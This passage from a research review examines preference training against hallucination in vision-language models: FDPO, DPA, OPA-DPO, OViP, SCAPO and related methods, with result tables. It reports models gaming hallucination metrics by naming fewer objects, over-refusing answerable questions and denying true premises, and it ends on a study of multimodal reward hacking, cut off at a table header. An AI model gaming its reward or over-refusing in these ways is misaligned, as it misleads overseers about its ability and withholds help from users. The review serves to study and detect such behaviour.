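Instead of choosing pairs by their likeness, developers can limit which words the loss acts on. An early method, fine-grained DPO (FDPO), needs no pairs at all. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had InstructBLIP describe 4,000 images four times each. Ten annotators then marked segments of the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, the last being for subjective remarks that the image can't settle. For a segment $y$ that follows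 the image, the question and the earlier text $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \begin{cases} \log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} & \text{if } y \text{ is accurate} \\[2ex] -\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} & \text{if } y \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

In "A blue bus is at the stop", FDPO's loss lowers the probability of "blue" after "A" and raises that of "bus is at the stop" after "A blue". Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of those later words too. FDPO also avoids differences in style between two writers, since one model wrote all the text. But it has no second response with "red" to compare with "blue", so the lost probability can go to "green". Without that response, $Z(x)$ doesn't cancel and the DPO derivation no longer applies. Surface cues can return if inaccurate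 segments share similar wording, for example if many begin with "there are also".

People checked descriptions of 50 new images. The accurate share of the factual text rose from 71 percent before training to 83 percent afterwards when the model always picked the most probable token. That is a 41 percent relative reduction in the inaccurate share. With random sampling, accuracy after training was 75 percent.

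The result depended on leaving the analysis segments out of the loss. When Gunjal and colleagues treated these segments as inaccurate, accuracy was 70 percent, and 58 percent with random sampling. They suspect that because many descriptions ended with a sentence of analysis, suppressing analysis made the model keep writing after it had run out of correct things to mention. Even the better version showed what they call "hints of overfitting", with descriptions that were more generic and perhaps less precise.

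Data-augmented phrase-level alignment (DPA) goes back to pairs but compares only the altered phrases. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, start with a correct response and replace objects, attributes, actions or places with false ones. The replacements come from a list of things that often appear together or from a language model. For short yes/no questions, they simply invert the answer. The probability of a phrase running from token $s$ to token $e$ is

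$$P = \prod_{j=s}^{e} \pi_\theta(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})$$

Training lowers this probability for each false phrase relative to the correct phrase in the same place. For the bus, it compares "red" with "blue" after "A" and leaves out the shared ending. This removes the direct downward push that Yuan and colleagues identified as a cause of likelihood displacement. It also prevents surface differences in the rest of the text from raising the objective.

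A relative comparison could still be satisfied if "red" became less likely, as long as "blue" fell further, so the loss also penalises KL divergence from a frozen reference model at each token. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the KL divergence is roughly six times as large when "red" is at 0.3 as when it is at 0.6. A strong enough penalty can therefore remove DPO's preference for the 0.3 outcome.

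DPA needs no human preference labels, but it must start from correct responses, and any errors in them carry over into training. The replacements may also be mistakes that the VLM would rarely make. In a captioning ablation, *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) found that negatives based on the model's own likely hallucinations worked better than GPT-written negatives like those DPA uses.

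The gains from DPA are modest. Sarkar and colleagues report that it lowered hallucination rates in image description by up to 4.2 percent and raised F1 on yes/no hallucination tests by up to 13.4 percent. In the comparison published with *CHAIR-DPO*, their version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucinated object in 32.2 percent of AMBER responses, down from 35.0, and its coverage rose from 51.7 to 53.0 percent. The hallucination rate was 30.9 percent for HA-DPO, with coverage of 49.8 percent, and 18.4 percent for *CHAIR-DPO* at $\beta = 0.5$, with coverage of 48.7 percent. The narrower loss seems to reduce hallucination less but preserve coverage better, though these models also learned from different data.

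A compromise is to compare whole responses but give the differing words more weight, as RLHF-V does. A recent version, in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), increases the weight of the span where two responses diverge most and adds a token-level KL term. It also compares the same response under clearer and less clear versions of the image. LLaVA-1.5's AMBER hallucination rate was 40.4 percent before training, 34.5 percent after DPO and 14.9 percent after the full method. The last figure reflects all these changes together, so it doesn't show how much the extra weight on the span contributed.

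### Whether the findings conflict

| Approach | Kind of likeness | What happens to similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V and VaPR | Wording | Developers create them on purpose |
| DA-DPO | Estimated factual quality | They stay, with a smaller factor |
| *CHAIR-DPO* | Object hallucination | Exact ties go |
| CHES filter | Internal representation | The highest-scoring pairs go |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when similarity of wording and difference in factual quality are measured separately. Two responses can have nearly identical wording even though one contains a clear factual error. Such a pair satisfies the aim of VaPR, and a filter on factual quality would keep it, provided the filter can detect the error. *CHAIR-DPO* and DA-DPO also conflict little, since *CHAIR-DPO* removes pairs with no measured difference, while DA-DPO found that the hardest quarter of its data was not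 the best to train on.

Matching the wording of the two responses reduces surface differences, but it may also make their hidden embeddings more similar, which would make likelihood displacement more likely. CHES scores don't settle this, because they also depend on response length. In VLMs, RLHF-V and VaPR improved several results with closely matched pairs, so matching the wording doesn't rule out improvement. ACPO's gains over DPO came from less closely matched data. For now, the evidence favours pairs with similar wording and a clear factual difference, but no VLM study has varied the kinds of similarity independently.

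Researchers could begin with images whose contents people have checked in detail and write an accurate description of each. They would make four types of pair. The rejected response would contain either one or three false details, and the wording around those details would either match the chosen response or differ from it. The same language model should rewrite the chosen and rejected responses in all four types, so that they can't be told apart by authorship, and the two responses in each pair should match in length. They would also compute the similarity of the hidden embeddings for every pair and select pairs so that this similarity varies within each type.

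Researchers would train the same VLM on each set with ordinary DPO and, separately, with a phrase-level loss, using the same number of pairs and several random seeds. Changing $\beta$ alone had a large effect on DA-DPO's results, so the comparison should cover several values of $\beta$ and include models at the same KL divergence from the reference model. People would then count errors and omissions in descriptions of new images, while the researchers track the probability of correct words before and after each changed detail.

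If wording is the main problem, pairs with identical surrounding text should produce fewer errors under both losses. If training suppresses the shared text, those pairs should do badly under ordinary DPO, and the correct words after each change should become less likely. The phrase-level loss should then prevent both problems. If neither wording nor the loss matters much, but similar hidden embeddings predict the errors, developers would need to select pairs separately for each model.

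## Whether fewer hallucinations mean better descriptions

A VLM can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects. For a photograph of ten objects, a caption that names only four, all correctly, has a lower hallucination rate than one that names ten and gets eight right.

| | Named objects that are false | Real objects covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten-object caption | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 |
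| Four-object caption | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 10 |

The four-object caption has a hallucination rate of zero but leaves out six objects. If the preferred caption in a dataset is always the one with the lower rate, a model can widen the margin by leaving out anything it identifies with low confidence. It would then hallucinate less without getting better at recognising objects.

### Measures of coverage

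AMBER's Cover score and the recall that some researchers report alongside CHAIR both measure the share of objects in an image that its caption mentions. AMBER's combined score does not include Cover, so if two models had the same yes/no F1 and wrote captions like the two above, the one with the four-object captions would score 10 points higher.

A model can cover more of the objects in an image without hallucinating more. When Wang and colleagues compared nine VLMs on AMBER, GPT-4V had both the lowest share of false objects (4.6 percent) and the highest coverage of real ones (67.1 percent). Qwen-VL's share of false objects was nearly as low (5.5 percent), but it covered only 49.4 percent of the real ones.

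Some preference studies report coverage alongside hallucination rates. They include *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and the study by Lim and colleagues, whose models lost coverage as they hallucinated less. Others leave it out. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) trains LLaVA-1.5-7B with a weighted form of DPO. Without the weights, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53 to 12 percent, but the main results don't include recall. Outside preference training, *PruneHal* (2025) also omits coverage, using three of AMBER's four description scores but not Cover.

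Methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it often show the same trade-off. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six of them on three VLMs. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, methods with lower hallucination rates tended to have lower recall (a correlation of 0.73) and lower AMBER coverage (0.70), though each correlation is based on only a few methods. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression".

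### What stopping earlier can reproduce

The most direct evidence on preference training comes from *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026), which examined four publicly released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 500 COCO images, all four hallucinated less than the original model but also named fewer of the objects actually in the images.

To measure how much of the improvement could come from naming fewer things, Lee made the original model end its captions earlier. A caption ends when the model generates a special end token, and adding a constant to that token's score makes the caption end sooner. For each preference-trained model, Lee raised the constant until the original model had the same recall, then compared the two models' hallucination rates.

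CHAIR-DPO lowered the share of false object mentions from 14.4 to 3.9 percent. Just stopping the original model earlier lowered the share to 6.3 percent at the same recall, achieving 77 percent of that reduction.

| Model | False mentions | Recall | Object types per caption | Reduction reproduced by stopping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 61% |
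| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | Unclear |

HA-DPO's reduction was too small for a reliable estimate. On a second set of 500 images, stopping reproduced 58, 61 and 74 percent of the reduction for the other three models. Preference training therefore improved on stopping, but only by about 1 to 5 percentage points at equal recall. This comparison used the original model as a counterfactual, so the percentages don't show what caused the trained models to hallucinate less.

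The trained models kept mentioning the same objects rather than stopping early, so at equal recall their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened ones. When Lee pushed RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to write more, these models regained only 2 to 9 percent of the lost recall, and about 95 percent of the added object mentions were repeats. The original model's caption of the same image named about half of the objects they had missed.

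Lee also tested whether training had improved the models' use of the image. Lee had each trained model score the original model's captions, then measured how much more training had lowered the log-probability of hallucinated objects than of real ones. For RLAIF-V, the difference was 4.2 with the right image and 0.9 with a wrong one, so most of it depended on what the image showed. For CHAIR-DPO, it was 0.5 with either image. CHAIR-DPO may have learned which objects are risky to mention in general, which would fit the view that models learn preferences without the image. These results cover only one base model and only objects, so they may not hold for colours and positions.

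### Finer-grained rewards in *Beyond Saying Less*

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, tried to train a model to hallucinate less without naming fewer real objects. They compared training methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and combined the two measures in a Caption Score:

$$\text{Caption Score} = \frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

where $H$ is the share of named objects that are false and $C$ is the share of real objects covered. The ten-object caption scores 80 percent and the four-object caption 57 percent.

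The comparison includes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and a reward ranks them. Training then makes every token of a better-than-average response more likely and every token of a worse one less likely. If the reward penalises only hallucination, the four-object caption ranks above the ten-object caption, and training makes the model less likely to mention the ten-object caption's eight correct objects as well as its two hallucinated ones.

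The last two columns of the table use the same COCO images with different labels. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and OPA-DPO is a variant of DPO designed for on-policy data.

| Training | AMBER | COCO labels | Expanded labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
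| SCAPO (their method) | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

The shortcut is clearest for GRPO and DAPO, whereas ordinary DPO slightly improved all three scores. However, DPO lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions from 83.9 to 71.8 percent, much as it lowered general ability in the DA-DPO experiments. OPA-DPO's score of 53.9 almost certainly reflects lower coverage. If coverage had stayed at the original 50.5 percent, the hallucination rate would have had to rise from 11.8 to about 42 percent to produce that score.

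Another test counted the separate factual claims that an AI judge extracted from each response, so it was not limited to a fixed list of objects. With a prompt for detailed descriptions, the average fell from 41.6 claims before training to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO, but stayed roughly the same with SCAPO.

Long and colleagues blame two features of the training signal. COCO labels cover few object types, so many correct statements receive no reward. The reward also applies to the whole response, so it can't separate the correct parts from the errors.

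To address the first problem, they built DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence), which records whether each of 160 object types is present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO training images. Qwen3.6-27B labelled the images. For each type, people then checked 30 random image-label pairs, revised the instructions if they found errors, and repeated the check until a sample contained none. Some errors could remain, since a type with 5 percent wrong labels would pass such a check about one time in five. With DOPA, the training signal covered an average of 5.1 objects per response, up from 2.7 with COCO labels.

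The second change, subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimisation (SCAPO), gives each part of a sentence its own reward. With the settings they used, this reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the part names any false object} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no object on the list} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a new real object and no false one} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats real objects} \end{cases}$$

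If there is no dog, the first part of "A bus is at the stop, with a dog beside it" still earns $+1$, and only the second part earns $-1$. The small penalty for naming no listed object discourages vague filler, but it also applies to correct statements about objects outside the 160 types.

Separate results for hallucination and coverage show where the improvement came from. Each cell gives the hallucination rate followed by coverage.

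| Training | AMBER | COCO labels | Expanded labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.9% / 64.0% | 15.1% / 64.3% | 11.8% / 50.5% |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 4.6% / 66.1% | 13.9% / 78.8% | 11.6% / 52.0% |
| SCAPO with DOPA | 4.8% / 73.2% | 13.4% / 73.7% | 9.4% / 69.6% |

Most of the gain is in coverage. For every 100 real objects under the COCO labels, the original model correctly named 64.3 and also named about 11.4 that were not in the image. After SCAPO with DOPA, it correctly named 73.7 and still added about 11.4 false ones. On AMBER, false objects rose slightly, from about 3.3 to 3.7 per 100 real ones. The hallucination rate therefore fell because the model named more real objects while making about as many errors. The choice of labels also matters, since training with COCO labels hardly improved coverage of other object types.

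Experiments with coarser rewards support the explanation for the shortcut. When a single reward for the whole response penalised only hallucination, the hallucination rate dropped to 4 percent but coverage fell sharply. Rewarding the whole response by its Caption Score increased coverage but raised the hallucination rate to 17 percent. Rewarding each object separately made training unstable and increased both coverage and hallucination.

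Training contributed less to SCAPO's yes/no results. Accuracy on AMBER's questions rose from 83.9 to 87.4 percent, but SCAPO first has the model describe the image and then adds that description to the question. The untrained model reached 86.9 percent with the same procedure. The caption results carried over to a second model, Qwen3-VL, whose Caption Score on AMBER rose from 76.0 to 78.8.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

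A VLM can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5 to decline questions beyond its knowledge. They asked the model each question ten times and treated the question as known if at least 70 percent of the answers were correct. Their preference pairs favour the correct answer over a refusal for known questions, and a refusal over one of the model's wrong answers for unknown ones.

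Song and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then trained with DPO or one of two preference losses that need no reference model, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). The table gives percentages of all 3,000 test questions, of which 60 percent were known and 40 percent unknown. The prompt did not mention refusing.

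| Training | Correct answers, 7B | Refusals of unknown questions, 7B | Correct answers, 13B | Refusals of unknown questions, 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 34.4 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 50.2 | 6.7 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 44.9 | 19.0 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 20.4 |

Fine-tuning reduced the 7B model's correct answers by a quarter and the 13B model's by nearly a third. Song and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, where the models refused questions they could have answered, but the table doesn't separate such refusals from wrong answers.

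DPO restored the correct answers, but the 7B model then refused only 14 percent of unknown questions, down from about 82 percent after fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a refusal is the rejected response in roughly 60 percent of the preference pairs, so a model can lower the loss somewhat by refusing less often, whatever the question. With ORPO, the 7B model refused 35 percent of unknown questions and answered about as many questions correctly as before any training.

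The main measure, the truthful rate, counts both correct answers and refusals of unknown questions. By this measure, fine-tuning alone did best in the table (67.1 percent for the 7B model), although it lost the most correct answers. A model that refused every question would score 40 percent, not far below the original model's 47.6. The improvement in the abstract, from 57.9 to 67.3 percent, is for CPO with a prompt that invites refusals and includes two examples. With that prompt, correct answers fell by 2.7 points.

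Preference training can cause a related problem on its own. Khayatan and colleagues wanted models to reject false premises, as in a question about the colour of a chair that isn't there. After their unweighted DPO training, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 71.2 percent of false premises on CP-Bench, up from 0.5 percent. But its acceptance of true premises fell from 100 to 75.5 percent, which means it wrongly denied, or refused to discuss, about a quarter of the objects that were there. Qwen2-VL-7B's acceptance of true premises fell from 88.0 to 75.3 percent.

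### Telling caution from reward hacking

Some users prefer an omission to an error, so lower coverage is not necessarily reward hacking. If each correct object adds 1 to a caption's score and each false one subtracts $c$, the ten-object caption scores $8 - 2c$ and the four-object caption scores 4, so the four-object caption is better when $c$ is greater than 2. An insurer using captions as evidence of damage might set $c$ high, while someone searching a photo collection may hardly mind a false label.

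Human ratings of usefulness would show which trade-off between errors and coverage people prefer. Raters should see the image, know what the description is for, and judge omissions as well as errors. If they prefer the trained model's descriptions, its lower coverage is legitimate caution, but if they prefer the original model's while the hallucination rate improves, training has improved the measure without making the descriptions more useful. RLHF-V's lower score for detailed description is a reason to check, though GPT-4 gave that score, not users.

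Comparing captions of equal length would show whether a model hallucinates less only because it writes less. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reduced average caption length from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. The modified model still wrote shorter captions than the original when both had the same word limit, so a shared limit is not enough for this comparison. The paper calls a length-matched comparison with human ratings its most important missing control.

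Captions can cover fewer objects without getting shorter. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's (93.4 versus 89.7 words) but named a third fewer types of object. When Lee matched the original model to the trained ones by length instead of recall, ending its captions earlier reproduced at most 24 percent of the reduction in hallucination. A fair test therefore needs to compare models at equal recall as well as equal length.

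When testing question answering, researchers should report accuracy on the questions that the model answered correctly before training. A model that has become appropriately cautious should mostly refuse questions it used to get wrong and still answer the others correctly. However, the earlier answers may have been right for the wrong reason. Khayatan and colleagues' LLaVA model originally accepted every true premise, but it also accepted nearly every false one, so its perfect score on true premises did not show that it had checked the image.

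Lee's analysis of POPE separates a change in caution from a change in ability. RLAIF-V answered "yes" less often than the original model, and its accuracy was 3.4 to 5.6 points lower. Lee then shifted the original model's threshold until it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V. The adjusted model's accuracy was within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's, and the two gave the same answer to about 97 percent of the questions. On this test, training had mainly raised the model's threshold for answering "yes".

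## Whether the model's own outputs or an explicit reward prevent the problem

If the model being trained writes both responses in a pair, the two share its style, and the rejected one contains a mistake the model actually makes. Developers can also return to an explicit reward, which can score anything the model writes, not only the responses in a fixed dataset. In both cases something has to judge the responses, and the model can learn the judge's mistakes.

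### Why an expert's answer can be hard to learn

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* makes a theoretical case for on-policy pairs, where a response is on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold. Suppose GPT-4V writes an excellent description that the VLM would almost never produce. If the trained model gives it positive probability while the reference model's probability approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit. The paper concludes that a model trained under the KL penalty can never learn such a response.

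A language model never assigns a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. For example, if a response has a probability of $e^{-100}$ under the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best model under the penalty gives it a probability of 1 percent only if its reward is about 9.5 higher than that of typical responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that one-sided labels imply an infinite difference in reward, so the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far DPO can raise the probability of a chosen response.

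The paper's second argument, about the gradient, is more convincing. Suppose a few training steps raise the description's log-probability from $-100$ to $-60$, which makes its implicit reward 4. If the rejected response hasn't changed, the factor that scales the pair's gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.018. Training on the pair then almost stops, even though the description's probability is still only $e^{-60}$ and the model will practically never write it.

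However, a probability threshold on whole responses is hard to apply. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *OViP* that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned an average log-probability of $-0.90$ per token to its own responses and $-1.23$ to rejected responses from an existing dataset. At those averages, a 100-token response would have a probability of about $e^{-90}$ or $e^{-123}$, respectively. Both are tiny, so whether a response counts as "on-policy" is a matter of degree.

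### OPA-DPO

On-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), the method in the same paper, brings the expert's text closer to the model's own outputs before DPO begins. The researchers took 4,800 samples from the RLAIF-V dataset and used the chosen responses as reference answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered each prompt. GPT-4V, given the image and the reference answer, rated every sentence for hallucination and corrected the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.

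They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the reference answers and the revised responses for two epochs. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point and the reference model for four epochs of DPO, which favoured the reference answer and the revised response over the original response. The loss also included mDPO's anchor and an image contrast that masked 30 percent of the pixels.

When DPO follows fine-tuning, the KL penalty measures distance from the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't count the movement during fine-tuning, which was most of the total. On 200 heavily revised responses, fine-tuning moved the 7B model by an average KL divergence of 0.276 per token, and the DPO stage then moved it by 0.025. DPO without prior fine-tuning moved it by 0.039.

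The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first and third columns show the percentage of responses with a hallucinated object.

| Training | AMBER | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning stage only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

If fine-tuning makes the expert's text learnable for DPO, the two stages together should reduce hallucination by more than their separate effects would predict. Each stage alone left about two thirds of the original AMBER rate, so two independent effects would give about 15 percent, but the actual rate was 11.6 percent. On Object HalBench, the same calculation gives 11.6 percent, slightly below the actual 13.0. The 13B model fits the theory better, with rates of 12.8 percent on AMBER and 16.3 percent on Object HalBench, where independent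 effects would give about 18.5 and 20.1.

Fine-tuning also trains the model on correct answers, regardless of its effect on the KL penalty. A better control would fine-tune the model on equally accurate text that does not make it more likely to produce GPT-4V's revisions, then run DPO on the same pairs.

Coverage rose slightly with fine-tuning but fell in the DPO stage. The researchers describe the final model as slightly conservative and accept the omissions as a trade-off. Liu and colleagues retested the released 7B model and measured AMBER coverage of 45.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for the original model. Its combined score for accuracy and coverage was also lower, but it did better than the original on open-ended questions.

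### Judges for the model's own responses

In RLAIF-V, the VLM writes both responses and another VLM chooses the one with fewer hallucinations. The OPA-DPO paper objects that both responses may contain the same hallucination, and training may then reinforce it along with the rest of the chosen response.

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) selects preference pairs from the model's own outputs, using a classifier that labels each response as hallucinated or not. LLaVA-1.5 writes five responses to a prompt, and the ones least and most likely to contain a hallucination become the chosen and rejected responses. The method drops prompts whose five responses all fall on the same side of the classifier's 50 percent threshold. Without this filter, there were nearly twice as many pairs, but the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench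 was 65 percent, compared with 34 percent with the filter and 61 percent before this training, so chosen responses with errors can leave a model hallucinating more than it did originally.

Their main ablation compares on-policy and off-policy pairs more directly than the OPA-DPO experiments do. Both versions use the same prompts and rejected responses, but the off-policy version replaces each chosen response with the dataset's reference answer. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.7 percent with on-policy pairs and 24.3 percent with off-policy pairs. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 34 and 48 percent, respectively.

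Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to which words the pairs suppress. If a VLM's most likely colour word is "blue" and neither response in a pair contains it, training doesn't push "blue" down directly. They prove that after an off-policy step, a hallucinated word such as "blue" stays more likely than every correct word except the one in the training example. If the example contains "red", "blue" stays more likely than "crimson", but "red" may overtake it.

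Their result also fits the view that models learn wording instead of facts, because replacing the chosen responses with reference answers means that the two responses in each pair have different writers. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by having the VLM paraphrase the reference answers in its own style and repeating the comparison.

Yu and colleagues also give less weight to pairs with large margins in either direction. With $\nu = 3$, they multiply the loss of each pair by

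$$w(m) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{m})(1+\nu e^{-m})} + \frac{2}{\nu+1}$$

The first term is the probability of a tie in a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The weight is 1 at a margin of 0, about 0.75 at 2 or $-2$, and about 0.52 at 5 or $-5$. Unlike DA-DPO's factor, this weight never gives easy pairs extra influence. The gain was small, about four fewer hallucinated responses on each of the two benchmarks.

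The classifier is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that takes the image, the question, a reference answer and the response as input. It was trained on 8,400 responses labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so it could mark a true detail as false because the reference answer omits it, or miss an error that the reference answer doesn't contradict, and the classifier can learn to make both mistakes.

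OViP updates the pairs throughout training. At each step, LLaVA-1.5 generates 16 responses to a prompt, and Qwen2.5-7B, another text-only model, scores each from 0 to 10 against a reference answer. In each pair, the chosen response must score above 5 and the rejected one below 5, and the gap must exceed both 3 points and two standard deviations. If no such pair exists and the worst response scores below 5, the reference answer becomes the chosen response, so some of the data are still off-policy. Under the judge's instructions, a response much more detailed than the reference should not count as very good, which could discourage correct additions.

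OViP also adds an image contrast. A language model describes a scene that should match the rejected response, and an image generator draws it. According to the instructions printed in the paper, however, the description should agree with the correct answer. If some of the generated images match the chosen response, the loss trains the VLM to assign a lower probability to a correct description.

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the VLM judge itself. They first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed descriptions by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. This worsened its hallucination scores, and more data worsened them further. They suggest that the weaker model learned to mention details it couldn't see. In OPA-DPO, fine-tuning on expert text had the opposite effect, perhaps because half of that text was the model's own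 responses with minimal corrections.

Chen and colleagues' method, OSCAR, relies on the VLM being better at checking whether an object is present than at describing a scene. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images, then asked it whether each object it had hallucinated was in the image. Removing the objects it now denied lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49 to 36 percent. They did not ask about the real objects in the captions, so the test doesn't measure how many correct mentions the same check would remove.

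OSCAR builds a tree of possible descriptions, one sentence at a time, and searches it for good continuations. The VLM scores each sentence by estimating the probability that every object it mentions is in the image. A complete description gets a further score for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition, but only if every COCO object it names is in the image's labels. DPO then trains on the best and worst paths through the tree, and on good and bad sentences that follow the same text. An object that isn't in the image can pass the first test if the VLM makes the same mistake when describing and checking, and can pass the second if it is outside the COCO categories. Because both tests check for objects, neither reliably detects a wrong attribute, such as the colour of a bus.

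*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) uses a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, as a judge. The method, ViPSy, generates new images from the captions of the VLM being trained. The judge lists what recurs in these images and the original, and the VLM being trained uses the list as a hint when writing new responses. The judge then picks the best- and worst-supported responses for DPO. The judge receives the image, but if it hallucinates an object, the mistake can enter both the hint and the preference label.

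### Whether on-policy training preserves coverage and general ability

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column adds up the changes in accuracy on four general tests.

| Training | AMBER false objects | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, response level | General tests, total change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | – |
| DPO on existing pairs | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.6% | −3.9 |
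| Iterative DPO | 3.9% | 48.7% | 27.1% | −3.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.1% | 49.8% | 9.4% | −6.7 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4% | 45.2% | 6.4% | −11.8 |
| GRPO, two epochs | 4.8% | 51.2% | 35.0% | −3.8 |
| OViP | 4.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% | +0.9 |

RLAIF-V's pairs were on-policy, yet general accuracy fell, so on-policy data alone don't prevent over-optimisation. Nam and Jeong also found that RLAIF-V scored 42.4 percent on CV-Bench, compared with 61.9 percent for the original model, but did no worse than the original on MMStar or MMVP. Their own method improved all three scores, by 2.0 to 7.3 points, and lowered the share of AMBER responses with a hallucinated object from 36.8 to 9.6 percent. Their main comparison doesn't include coverage.

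OViP was the only method in the table that improved on the original model in every column, although it hallucinated more than most of the others. Part of the benefit seems to come from updating the pairs during training. With the same loss, online training scored at least 4 points higher than offline training on a combined index of five hallucination benchmarks. This difference is substantial, since OViP's result after two epochs is set at 10 points on the index.

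The same experiments come close to showing how quality changes during VLM preference training. Liu and colleagues tested each model at several points over two epochs. The index eventually fell with every method that did not update its preference pairs online, most sharply when both epochs used an existing dataset. With online training, it kept rising, apart from an initial dip with DPO. The index takes coverage into account, so a model can't raise it simply by saying less, but it consists of automatic scores and doesn't measure distance from the reference model.

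### Explicit rewards

LLaVA-RLHF (Sun et al., 2023) was an early attempt to limit reward hacking in VLMs by giving the reward model additional facts, such as human-written captions, along with the image and the response. If the reward model mistakes a red bus for a blue one, it might reward a response that gives the wrong colour. A caption that mentions a red bus could correct this error, but the added facts can't help with details they omit.

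The approach did not reliably reduce hallucination in later tests. In the OPA-DPO paper's comparison, 46.6 percent of the 7B version's AMBER responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 34.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Sun and colleagues also changed the supervised training that preceded RLHF, so the reward model may not be responsible for the difference.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* names Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o as examples of current models whose post-training includes reinforcement learning. Because human evaluation is too expensive at this scale, more and more developers use automatic rewards, such as answer matching, format rules, keyword checks and AI judges. Models trained this way could also be trained with a direct preference objective at another stage. The on-policy DPO studies above mostly test LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so their results may not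 carry over to these newer models.

### Reward hacking from 2 to 32 billion parameters

The reward-hacking study trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct at 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Its main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The researchers compared three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward checks the form of the response and strongly favours refusal.
- The answer-aware reward also looks for keywords from a reference answer.
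- The evidence-aware reward adds keyword checks for visual evidence and penalties for hallucination.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged true correctness. The hacking rate is the share of responses that this judge classified as reward hacking. The last column gives the share of responses that it scored lower than those of the supervised model that reinforcement learning started from. All figures are percentages for questions with a clear right decision.

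| Model size | Hacking, outcome-only | Hacking, answer-aware | Hacking, evidence-aware | Worse responses, answer-aware |
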